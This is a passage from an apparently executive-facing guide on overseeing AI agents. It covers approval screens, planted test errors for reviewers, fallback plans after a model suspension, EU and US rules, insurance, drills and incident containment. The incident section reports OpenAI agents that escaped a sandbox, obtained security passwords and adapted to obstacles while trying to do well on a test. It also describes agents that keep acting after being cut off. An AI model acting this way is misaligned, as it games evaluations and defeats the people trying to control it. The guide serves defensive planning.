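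| A second check that repeats half the false alarms | 8.1 | 500 | 1.6% | 42 hours |
| Two independent monitors, either of which can raise an alarm | 9.9 | 1,990 | 0.5% | 167 hours |

The independent second check misses almost one more dangerous session a day but cuts review time by 98%. If people then review more carefully and recognize more than 67% of the dangerous sessions they see, up from 60%, the company catches more of them overall than it did without the check. This seems achievable when nearly half the alarms are real and reviewers have half an hour for each.

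The benefit depends on the two checks making different mistakes. Two copies of one model reading the same log will often be wrong together. It is better for one check to read the agent's log and the other to look at what actually happened, for instance in the bank account. People and software can also miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused about 15% of the commands that the automated check blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (about 5%) that it missed. Adding the testers' refusals to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to just 89.6%.

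A dangerous session can finish while its alarm is still queued for review. Under the pause rule, if the harm avoided would be more than 112 times the cost of holding a session, the company should hold every flagged session until someone reviews it.

### Designing the approvals

The easiest improvement is to ask people for fewer approvals. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run individual commands but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since people may reject a plan because they want something different. Still, a plan gives them a decision worth thinking about. The company should allow harmless, reversible actions, block those it would never permit, and ask people only about the rest. For the retailer, an ordinary order from an approved supplier needs no approval, an attempt to add a supplier fails automatically, and an order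 for a product the shop has never sold needs a buyer's approval. The system's owner should set these rules, because Yan's results suggest that individual users will mostly choose to decide later.

The approval screen should show what an action will do. A reviewer can refuse "Delete 48,000 customer records; last backup 19 hours ago" much more easily than a line of code. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests also showing whether the action can be undone. A conventional program should work out these facts from the company's own records, since the agent may repeat its own mistake when describing the action. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, so more explanation from the AI is not a safe substitute for these facts.

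A delay gives people a second chance to catch an irreversible action. The retailer could hold outgoing emails for ten minutes and changes to a supplier's bank details for a day. The delay only prevents harm if a person or a monitor checks the action during that time.

A company can test whether reviewers are paying attention by slipping in requests it knows to be wrong, as Anthropic's vendor did, with the software set so that approving them does nothing. A test with five such requests would reveal very little. With 50, if reviewers catch 30, the true rate is probably between 46% and 74%. Telling reviewers their results may also help. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues saw theirs halfway through, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain some of the increase. The company should tell staff that it plants test cases, and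 if results are poor, it should first look at the reviewers' workload and the screen they use. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and taking a second look at long runs of approvals by one person.

Companies often measure how frequently people override a system, but the rate alone says little about how well they do it. Suppose two reviewers each handle 1,000 requests, including 30 planted errors, and the other 970 are all correct:

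| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors rejected | 24 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Correct requests rejected | 6 of 970 | 29 of 970 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |

Reviewer B did no better than someone rejecting requests at random. Some of the guidance Green examined treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really reviewing its output. A and B would score the same on a test of how often they agree with the algorithm, and a target for overrides would encourage B to reject more correct requests. The company should track the share of planted errors that reviewers reject and the share of correct requests they reject by mistake.

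### Telling a working override from a ceremonial one

An override is ceremonial when a person appears in the procedure but hardly ever changes the outcome. Reviewers' own opinions are poor evidence either way, given how confident people were in these experiments when they missed errors. Executives can learn more by looking at the conditions under which people work:

| | Working override | Ceremonial override |
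|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to examine a doubtful request | 400 requests in an eight-hour shift, or 72 seconds each |
| Information | The underlying records | Only the agent's summary |
| Authority | A refusal takes effect at once | A refusal is a recommendation to a manager |
| Incentives | Credit for errors caught as well as speed | Targets for speed alone |
| Evidence | Results from planted errors | A log of signatures |

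Leaders can also trace what happened after a recent refusal to see whether it prevented the unwanted result. A manager may have reversed the refusal, or the agent may have reached the same result in another way.

If reviewers had 72 seconds for each request, the executive who set that workload should answer for the errors they missed. Otherwise the company will have hired people mainly to take the blame, which Green warns about.

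### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 requires human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include many of those used in hiring, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. The retailer's purchasing agent is probably not among them. The company that develops a high-risk system, or sells it under its own name, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The text reproduced by activeMind.legal and other legal sites requires that the people assigned to oversee it be able to:

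- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor how it is working;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Article 26 requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

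The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed these rules from August 2, 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* gives the new date as December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028.

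The requirement about automation bias may achieve little, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions don't prevent the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on the companies that supply AI systems and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. The company using the system usually controls much of that context, including how many cases each reviewer must handle. A bank could buy a credit system with every feature that article 14 requires and still give its staff 72 seconds per applicant, although a regulator might then ask whether the staff had the support that article 26 requires.

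## Planning and rehearsing for operation without the AI

A company that relies on an AI system needs a fallback, meaning the people, older system or other supplier that will do the work when the AI is off. A bank employee who rejects a credit system's answer still has to decide on the loan, and a retailer that shuts off its purchasing agent still has to restock its shelves. The company may also need the fallback when it didn't choose to turn the AI off, as some of Anthropic's customers discovered in June 2026.

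### The loss of Fable 5

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off access for all foreign nationals, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company disabled both models for everyone and left its older models running.

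Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Buying the model through a cloud provider didn't protect users from the shutdown. Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) records that at 9:26 p.m. Amazon's cloud business announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on July 1, with the cloud platforms to follow, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

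The effect on customers depended on how each product had integrated the model. GitHub (2026) told users that Copilot, its coding assistant, had lost Fable 5 but kept the other Claude models. On GitLab, a competing platform for programmers, anyone who had selected Fable 5 got an error and had to choose another model by hand (incident record in GitLab's *Duo*, 2026). At Netlify, which passes customers' requests on to AI models, requests for Fable 5 failed (notice in Pingoru's *AI Gateway*, 2026). The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reports that sessions already running began to fail, which would have left some agents' tasks unfinished.

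Cosmic, which sells software for managing website content, had a fallback ready and moved every agent that used Fable 5 to an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8. Spiro (2026) writes in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that customers had no downtime. Spiro works for Cosmic and was promoting its product, so the claim deserves some caution, but the method is simple and there's no obvious reason it would fail. The agents stayed on Opus 4.8 after July 1 unless a customer changed them back. A temporary substitute can become permanent this way if nobody is assigned to review it.

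Some security teams found an older model to be a poor substitute. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes companies that were using Mythos to find flaws in their software and had to stop before they finished. More than a hundred technology executives signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban.

The June episode was a mild test. Gartner's *First Take* (2026) points out that Fable 5 had been available for only three days, which limited the immediate impact. Hardly any company could have let staff go or redesigned its work around the model in that time. The episode therefore shows how quickly companies could switch models, but it reveals little about how they would manage without AI or after losing a model they had relied on for a year.

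Later shutdowns could be harder. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act and two other bills introduced in Congress since July, and advises companies to plan for a shutdown they did not order.

### Listing services and setting time limits

The plan should start from the services the company provides rather than the models it uses, because customers care whether their orders arrive. For each service, someone has to trace where AI is used, including inside other companies' products. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises looking for internal tools, sales platforms and coding software that send requests to a model in the background. A retailer that has never signed a contract with Anthropic could still lose part of its website when Anthropic withdraws a model.

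The time limit for each service depends on when the harm becomes unacceptable. Suppose the retailer's shelves start to empty two days after ordering stops, and buyers need half a day to set up ordering by hand. The retailer then has a day and a half to notice the problem and decide to use the fallback. If the only manager who can decide is away from Friday evening until Monday morning, the retailer can tell without a test that the plan would be too slow for a failure on Friday night.

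Part of the retailer's plan might look like this:

| Service | Longest acceptable outage | Fallback | What gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud checks on online orders | 10 minutes | Simple rules that hold large or unusual orders | More honest customers wait |
| Replies to customers | 4 hours | Staff with standard replies, urgent cases first | Longer waits |
| Restocking | 2 days | Repeat last month's orders; buyers handle exceptions | Too much of some goods, too little of others |
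| New product descriptions | 1 month | None | New products go on sale late |

The head of each service should propose its limit, but an executive needs to compare the limits, because most managers consider their own service urgent and the same twenty spare employees can't cover four services at once.

### Choosing a fallback

| Fallback | Time to start | Main drawback | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
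| Staff | Hours, if they're trained and available | Expensive and slow | The volume is too high, or their skills have faded |
| Older model from the same supplier | Minutes | Lower quality | The supplier itself has an outage |
| Model from another supplier | Minutes if tested in advance, otherwise weeks | A second contract and a second round of testing | Both suppliers depend on something that breaks |
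| Simple rules | Minutes | Handles unusual cases badly | Conditions change and nobody updates the rules |
| Closing the service | At once | Lost sales, angry customers | People can't safely do without it |

Gartner recommends choosing a fallback based on the risk of the work rather than accepting whatever model the supplier substitutes. Work that can't tolerate lower quality or different safety behavior should pause. Work that depended on the best model's ability may have to go back to people.

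Automatic switching works well for an ordinary outage. On July 16, Fable 5 produced errors in Copilot for four and a half hours, and nearly a third of requests failed at the peak. Users could avoid the errors by choosing another model or the "Auto" setting, according to GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026).

But the same feature is dangerous when a company has stopped an agent on purpose. The software that redirects requests may treat the stop as an outage and restart the agent on a different model, with all its old permissions. The kill switch has to override this software. If the agent was overpaying suppliers because its instructions were ambiguous, a new model given the same instructions may overpay them too. So after a loss of control, the fallback should begin with narrower permissions, or with people doing the work.

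Switching to a substitute can also break promises the company has made. Copilot customers who used Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's output for up to 30 days, while the other Claude models in Copilot involved no data retention. A software firm that had promised its clients no retention could fall back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, but not the other way around. Greenberg Traurig suggests checking customer commitments, data rules and industry regulations before switching, and recording which substitute the company used. Staff are unlikely to do this carefully in an emergency, so the company should approve its substitutes in advance.

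Moving to another supplier is usually harder than executives expect. Bain & Company cites a survey of more than 500 U.S. executives by Zapier, which sells software for connecting other programs. Of those who had tried to switch AI suppliers, 58% said the attempt had failed or taken far more effort than expected. In an IBM survey of 1,000 executives, 71% said changing their main AI vendor or model would be difficult, according to IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk*. Zapier and IBM have an interest in these findings, since both sell products that promise to make switching easier. Even so, instructions written for one model often work worse on another, and staff have to test them to find out where.

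### When the fallback fails too

The older Claude models were the obvious fallback in June, but they were unreliable. The outage tracker IsDown (2026) lists errors on Opus 4.8 just over an hour after Anthropic posted notice of the suspension. On June 16, about 10% of requests to all Sonnet and Opus models failed for 37 minutes, and requests to Opus 4.8 kept failing at that rate for another 80 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). Opus 4.8 had errors again for 42 minutes on June 17 and for about an hour on June 19. The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) reported problems with several models on June 23.

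Anthropic did not attribute Opus 4.8's errors to a surge of customers leaving Fable 5, and Opus 4.8 also had errors on June 8. Thoughtworks (2026) describes a major Claude outage on June 2, a week before Fable 5 existed. Whatever the cause, a company whose only fallback was another Claude model had some hours of disruption that month.

A 10% error rate disrupts an agent more than a chatbot. If a task takes 20 requests and each has a 10% chance of failing, the agent will finish only 12% of its tasks without an error (0.9^20). If the agent retries each failed request once, and the retry is equally likely to fail, the figure rises to 82%. But when thousands of customers' programs retry at once, they can overload a service that is recovering.

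A second supplier helps, but it may fail at the same time as the first. On the morning of September 3, 2026, Claude, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok all had outages. Going by the times in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026), all three outages overlapped for about an hour and a half. Nobody has shown a common cause. The overlap may have been a coincidence, or traffic from one service may have strained the next.

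Tauschek also describes a clearer case from June 2025, when a faulty update at Google Cloud caused errors for about three hours. Several services at Cloudflare, a separate company, failed too because one of them stored data with a supplier that the Google outage had affected. A customer that used one company to back up the other could have lost both. The company should list the cloud provider, login system and network that each fallback relies on, and compare them with the main system's. The problem is larger when many companies share one supplier, since they will all be looking for the same spare capacity.

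The fallback for the most urgent services should therefore include something that needs no AI model, even if it is crude. For example, a rule that holds every order over $500 for a person to check will annoy some customers, but it will work even when no AI model is available.

### A support desk without its AI

Suppose a support desk receives 10,000 cases a day. AI resolves 70% of them (7,000), and 100 employees resolve the other 3,000, or 30 each. The AI then stops completely for three days. The company could have 20 spare employees or 100. The calculation assumes that:

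- cases arrive at the same rate every day, and there was no backlog before;
- the spare employees are trained and start at once;
- everyone still resolves 30 cases a day, whether or not the AI would normally have handled them;
- no customer gives up, and none writes twice;
- when the AI returns, the regular staff go back to their usual 3,000 cases a day and the spare staff work only on the backlog.

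| | 20 spare employees | 100 spare employees |
|---|---|---|
| Cases resolved each day | 3,600 | 6,000 |
| Added to the backlog each day | 6,400 | 4,000 |
| Backlog after three days | 19,200 | 12,000 |
| Days to clear it with spare staff alone | 32 | 4 |
| Days to clear it if the AI can also handle 50% more than usual | 5 | 2 |

With 20 spare employees, clearing the backlog from a three-day outage takes another month unless the AI helps. The AI can help only with cases it can handle, so during the outage staff should first do urgent cases and the difficult ones that the AI would have passed to them anyway. The company also needs to know whether its AI supplier will allow the extra requests, because suppliers often limit how many a customer can send.

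At $50,000 a year each, the 80 extra staff would cost $4 million a year. If the company has one such outage a year, that works out to about $556 for each of the 7,200 cases they would keep out of the backlog. Borrowing trained people from other departments for three days would cost far less, provided the same outage hasn't made those departments busy too.

Simple rules may help more than spare employees. If a web form and some standard replies could settle 40% of the AI's usual cases, they would handle 2,800 a day. With 20 spare employees, the backlog would then be 10,800 cases instead of 19,200, which is lower than with 100 spare employees and no rules.

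Some of the assumptions are optimistic. If one in ten of the customers waiting at the end of each day wrote again the next day, the backlogs would grow to about 21,200 and 13,200. Employees may also work more slowly than usual because they will have lost any help the AI gave them with their own cases.

### Keeping people able to do the work

If each employee handled 30 cases, the support desk would need 333 employees to do everything by hand. It has 100, some of whom may never have handled the cases that now go to the AI. A plan that relies on staff gets weaker each year even if it isn't revised, because experienced people leave and those who stay get out of practice.

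There is some evidence from medicine that people lose skill after they start using AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centers that had started using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. When working without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the centers introduced AI, but in only 22.4% in the three months after. The study wasn't a randomized trial, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the decline.

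Some skills last better than others. Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with much of the automation turned off (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). Most could still control the plane by hand, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were, working out what to do next and recognizing a failed instrument. Office staff may also remember how to enter an order long after they have lost the ability to judge whether it makes sense.

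The simplest protection is to keep people doing some of the work. The retailer's buyers could place the orders themselves one day a month, or about 5% of working days. This will be somewhat less efficient, and managers under pressure will be inclined to skip it, so the practice day should have a fixed date and appear in the report to the board's committee.

### What a supplier can promise

No contract could have kept Fable 5 running in June, because a supplier can't agree to ignore a government order. Gartner notes that most companies' agreements were not written with such an order in mind, and recommends checking their terms on availability and *force majeure*, the clause that excuses a supplier when events are beyond its control. A contract can still require the supplier to warn customers immediately, stop charging them, and let them leave without a penalty if the model stays off for more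 than a few days, though Tauschek points out that credits for an outage don't keep anybody working.

Notice periods matter more often, because suppliers regularly retire models. On July 31, GitHub (2026) announced that it would remove six models from Copilot on September 1, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of Claude Opus. A company that needs six weeks to test a replacement could not finish in that time. It should ask for longer notice and start testing the likely successor before the supplier announces a retirement.

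Version pinning means specifying the exact version of a model that the company's agents will use, so the supplier can't replace it without notice. This protects the company from untested changes in behavior but doesn't help if the supplier withdraws that version. On June 12, an agent pinned to Fable 5 would have stopped working, while one that used whatever model was available might have continued with a model nobody had tested. The company can get most of both advantages by pinning a main version and an approved substitute, and keeping their names in a setting that staff can change without rewriting the program.

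A model can also behave differently after it is restored. Anthropic restored Fable 5 with a new filter that blocked more harmless coding requests than before and sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Customers that switched back on July 1 without testing could have found an older model handling some of their requests.

The exit terms should let the company take its records, instructions and test cases in a form that another supplier can use. They should also set how long the old service will continue during the move. TSB's case is a warning, because the bank gave up its contractual right to the main alternative platform before it knew that the new one worked.

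### DORA, the EU's rules for financial firms

Banks, insurers and most other financial companies in the EU have less freedom over these choices. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 17, 2025, makes the board ultimately responsible for managing technology risk, including the risk from suppliers. Its definition of a technology service is broad enough to cover an AI model that a firm uses over the internet, though the act doesn't single out AI.

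The strictest duties apply when a service supports a "critical or important" function, such as processing payments. For these functions, DORA requires a firm to:

- keep a register of its technology contracts that shows which ones support critical functions;
- assess, before signing, whether the contract would make it too dependent on one supplier or on several connected ones;
- have a documented exit plan, tested and reviewed, for moving the work to another supplier or back in-house;
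- obtain contract terms on notice, continuity and a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service;
- test its continuity plans at least once a year.

DORA doesn't require a second supplier, and it relies heavily on an orderly exit, in which the old supplier keeps working while the firm moves. That would have been little use on June 12, when customers had only hours. A bank with a 12-month plan for leaving its AI supplier would still need a separate plan for the first evening without it.

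Companies outside finance could adopt most of this list. The tested exit plan is probably the most valuable item, because so many migrations in Zapier's survey went badly.

### What insurance may leave out

Insurers have been excluding AI losses from ordinary policies. In 2025, the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, including directors' and officers' cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for U.S. insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. By contrast, Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla, working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began selling cover for losses caused by AI product errors.

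Policies differ a great deal, so a company should check its own for these gaps:

| Loss | Where cover might come from | Common gap |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's model is down for three hours | Cyber policy that covers interruptions at suppliers | Waiting period, often 8 to 12 hours |
| Government orders the model off | The same policy | Exclusion for acts of government |
| Company stops its own agent as a precaution | Cyber policy with cover for voluntary shutdown | May apply only to a cyberattack, or need the insurer's consent |
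| Agent harms a customer | Professional or general liability policy | New AI exclusions |

None of the confirmed outages on September 3 lasted four hours, so a policy with an eight-hour waiting period would have paid nothing. The June suspension lasted longer than any such waiting period, but an insurer could have contested a claim by citing the government's order or arguing that a customer with Opus 4.8 still had a working service.

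The insurance gap for voluntary shutdowns deserves the most attention from executives, because it may make staff hesitate to stop a system. If the policy requires the insurer's consent, an engineer on call at night may feel obliged to wait for it. Before any incident, the company should ask the insurer in writing whether stopping an agent on suspicion would affect its cover.

### Rehearsing the plan

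| Exercise | What people do | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Talk through an invented incident | Disagreements about who decides; missing contacts | Whether anything works |
| Announced live shutdown | Switch the AI off and do the work without it | Forgotten dependencies; real speed and quality | How people react when unprepared |
| Unannounced test | The same, with only a few people knowing in advance | Time to notice; whether anyone answers at night | The strain of a long outage |

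A discussion exercise takes an afternoon and can follow the events of June. At 5:30 p.m. on a Friday, the supplier announces that its best model will go offline that evening. Participants work out who in the company would find out, and how. At 10 p.m., the older model starts failing one request in ten. On Monday, a large customer asks which model has been reading its data. On Wednesday, the supplier still can't say when service will return, and the backlog has passed 19,000. The organizer should then run the exercise again, this time with the company itself switching off the agent because it has been paying the wrong suppliers. Participants who moved the agent to another model in the first version will need a different solution.

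A live shutdown tests whether the phone list is current and the spare staff remember their passwords, which people tend to assume in a discussion. The first shutdown can involve one team for an hour on a quiet day, with the AI ready to be switched back on. Later ones can last a full day, since an hour isn't long enough to show how a backlog grows or how tired people get. Where a shutdown could hurt someone, as in a hospital, the exercise should use a copy of the system with invented patients.

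Tauschek recommends measuring how long the switch takes, the quality of the work, the backlog, the cost, and the return to the main supplier. These results should replace the guesses in the plan. If employees in a support desk drill each resolve 22 cases a day without AI, instead of the estimated 30, 120 people can handle only 2,640 cases a day, and the three-day backlog is 22,080 instead of 19,200. To check quality, an experienced employee can review a sample of cases without knowing whether a person or the AI handled them.

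Companies often forget to rehearse restarting a system after a shutdown. In February 2017, an operator at Amazon's cloud business took too many storage servers offline by mistake. According to Tauschek, recovery took more than four hours because the company hadn't fully restarted those systems in years. When restarting an AI agent, staff need to find the tasks it left half done and make sure it doesn't repeat a payment or order.

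Unannounced tests make sense only after announced ones go well, since a surprise adds little when everyone already knows the fallback is broken. Somebody outside the affected team must be able to end the test at once. Managers should not blame slow responders, or staff will learn to suspect a test whenever something fails. A kill switch drill can double as a fallback rehearsal if the agent stays off for the rest of the day.

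### Evidence that rehearsal helps

Most figures on AI and continuity come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Keepit, a data backup and recovery vendor, surveyed more than 300 IT decision-makers. In Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026), 94% were confident that their recovery plans covered AI agents, but only 32% said they tested those plans monthly. Monthly testing is a demanding standard, and the other 68% may include companies that test every quarter. Still, ISACA's finding that only 12% had a documented and regularly tested process for stopping AI suggests that much of this confidence is not based on regular testing. In DLA Piper (2026), a law firm's survey, 55% of respondents in Australia and New Zealand said cyber breaches had already disrupted the suppliers and systems behind their AI.

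IBM's 2022 report on the cost of data breaches found that companies with a response team and a tested plan lost $2.66 million less per breach, on average, than companies with neither. The difference doesn't measure the value of testing alone, because companies that rehearse are probably also better at security in other ways. IBM also has a commercial interest in the finding, since it sells help with rehearsals and security.

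Independent research supports more modest claims about exercises. *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina and colleagues, 2017) reviewed studies of emergency exercises in health care. The exercises generally improved participants' knowledge and confidence, but there was much less evidence on whether organizations then did better in real emergencies. Improving confidence alone is of doubtful value, since Keepit's respondents were already confident.

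Hospitals have also had problems when staff didn't know or follow the backup procedure. *Implications of electronic health record downtime* (Larsen et al., 2018) examined 76 reports of patient safety problems that occurred while computer records were unavailable. In nearly half, staff hadn't followed the backup procedure or there wasn't one. The reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they can't show how often the procedures worked.

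Facebook's 2021 outage is probably the best illustration of the benefits and limits of drills, though the account comes from the company itself. For years Facebook had run drills in which it took a service, a data center or a whole region offline, and it credited them with helping engineers bring everything back without overloading the system. But it had never rehearsed losing its entire internal network, which is what happened that day. A company that has practiced losing one model should next practice losing its main supplier, along with the login system and chat program its staff would use to organize the response.

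## Handling the incident: containment, reporting, orders to stop and restart

When staff lose control of an AI agent, they have to stop it, work out what it has done and tell people outside the company, mostly before anyone understands the cause. If they do these things in the wrong order, the agent may keep operating through an account they overlooked, or the company may destroy the records it needs to investigate. Staff also may not know everything they have switched off or be able to switch it back on, as they would in a drill.

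### The first hour, day and week

| When | What to do | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Stop the agent and cancel its credentials. Disconnect its machines, copy what is in their memory, then turn them off. Start a written record with times | Engineer on call |
| First day | Find every other copy, session and scheduled task. Stop the automatic deletion of logs. Warn outsiders who may be affected. Call the director who chairs the oversight committee. List the reporting deadlines | One named incident leader, with a lawyer |
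| First week | Replace every password and key the agent could have read. Reconstruct what it did. File the first reports. Give the board a written account | The executive responsible for the system |

The search for copies should start with the company's inventory, but that won't include any that staff never recorded. The cloud provider's bill is a useful check, because every running copy uses computing power that somebody pays for. Each system the agent could reach should also have a record of recent logins.

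Responders should replace passwords for the company's security tools within hours, because OpenAI's agents obtained some such passwords in July. They should also discuss the incident somewhere the agent can't read. If it has access to company email or chat, the first conversations should be by phone.

The first call to the board can take ten minutes. Directors need to know whether the agent is still running, which details are certain and which are guesses, who outside the company has heard about the incident, and whether management needs a decision from them.

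### Stopping the agent without destroying the evidence

Turning off a machine erases its memory, which may hold the agent's current task, its messages to other agents and any keys it has collected. Investigators will want all of this, but the agent may do more harm if it keeps running while they copy the data.

Isolating the agent first removes most of this conflict. Suppose copying the memory of the retailer's purchasing agent takes ten minutes. If the agent can still place orders, at $20,000 a minute, the delay could cost $200,000. If responders have already blocked the agent's login to the ordering system and disconnected its machine from the network, the delay costs almost nothing. When nobody can isolate the machine within a few minutes, the engineer should cut the power and accept the loss of evidence. The company should write that rule down beforehand so that an engineer who follows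 it doesn't have to defend the choice to investigators.

Security teams sometimes let a human intruder continue for a while to learn what the intruder wants. Taking that risk with an AI agent is unwise, because the agent may act faster than anyone can watch and may harm other companies while the team observes it.

A deployer should ask its AI supplier on the first day of an incident to keep all records of the agent's requests. If they have agreed that the supplier retains nothing, the deployer will have only its own logs. Developers also have to preserve the model, because they can't reproduce the behavior or test a remedy without it. OpenAI encrypted its research model after the July break-in, which preserved the evidence and made the model harder to run again.

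### Warning people outside the company

A company should warn outsiders as soon as it has good reason to think its agent reached their systems, even if it can't yet prove it. Checking a false warning takes the recipient some hours, but a delay may leave them no chance to limit the damage. The message can be short: when the agent was active, which network addresses it used, what the company doesn't know yet, and the number of an engineer who will answer at night.

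Lawyers may want to delay the message because it could read as an admission of fault. They can approve a template in advance so that the company doesn't have to resolve their concerns while an agent is inside someone else's database.

### Accidental and adversarial incidents

Gruetzemacher's framework for managing a loss of control is the most detailed so far. It builds on a standard sequence for computer security incidents from NIST, the U.S. standards agency: prepare, detect and analyze, contain and recover, then learn from what happened. The framework divides incidents into accidental ones, in which systems interact too fast or depend on each other too closely, and adversarial ones, in which an AI system works against the people trying to stop it.

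| | Accidental | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Example in a company | Two agents send each other work in an endless loop | An agent keeps finding new ways to act after engineers cut it off |
| First response | An automatic circuit breaker | A planned series of stronger measures, each needing higher approval |
| When to lift the measures | After a check, with the system restarting in a restricted "safe mode" | Only after people have verified that the threat is gone |

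The framework also sorts responses into three classes by the damage they cause. Class 0 measures affect no more than a single data center. Class 1 measures restrict networks or computing power more widely, and class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure such as electricity. A company acting alone will almost always take class 0 measures.

The most useful idea for companies is to separate containment, which stops the harm for now, from what Gruetzemacher calls threat neutralization, which removes its cause. A company that lifts containment before it has removed the cause is exposed to the same harm again. OpenAI did roughly this when it restarted its evaluations on July 7.

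The division into accidental and adversarial cases is harder to use. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework doesn't explain how responders would tell one from the other, and that it leaves out detection and verification. OpenAI's agents don't fit neatly into either category. They were trying to do well on a test, not to escape human control, but they adapted to obstacles much as an adversary would. Responders who can't tell should assume the case is adversarial, because mistaking an adversarial case for an accident could lead them to restart a system that can still do harm, while the opposite mistake would only keep an agent off for longer than necessary.

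The framework is also untested. It draws on stock market halts and emergency reactor shutdowns, but engineers understand those systems far better than anyone understands a large AI model. It was written for global catastrophes, so a company has to scale it down.

### Who must be told, and when

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes, since January 1, 2026 |
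| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, to the state | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | No. It takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Yes, since August 2, 2025 |
| EU code of practice | Developers that signed it, to the AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Yes, but signing is voluntary |
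| EU AI Act, article 73 | Suppliers of high-risk systems, to national regulators | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most other cases | Not in practice until the postponed high-risk rules begin in December 2027 |
| U.S. securities rules (Form 8-K) | Companies with shares listed in the United States, to investors | 4 business days after deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material | Yes, since December 2023 |
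| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Companies responsible for the personal data involved, to a data protection regulator | 72 hours after learning of a breach | Yes, since 2018 |

These deadlines run from different moments. Suppose a listed developer that has signed the EU code learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that its agent has stolen personal data from another company, and decides on Wednesday that the incident is material to investors. If every rule applies, the data protection report is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, the report under the code on Saturday, the securities filing on Tuesday of the following week, and the report to California a week after that. The written record kept from the first hour will show when the time for each report began to run. Regulators will notice if the reports conflict, so one person should check them all against the same set of facts.

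A company that only uses AI has few duties under the AI laws in the table, which are mostly aimed at developers and suppliers. Its deadlines come mainly from its contracts and from older rules on data, securities and its own industry.

California's 15-day reporting deadline applies to a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). The law also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. At a hearing on August 10, a state official said the OpenAI break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Nobody had been hurt, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law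 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

Europe's rules could apply to a similar case sooner, because the code of practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody is injured. But the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so lawyers could dispute whether the rules cover an unreleased model.

A company whose incident falls outside these rules can still report it with little effort. California's form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved a model in internal use, according to the statute as published by Counsel Stack. Members of the public can also file reports. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts the penalty for failing to make a legally required report at up to $1 million per violation.

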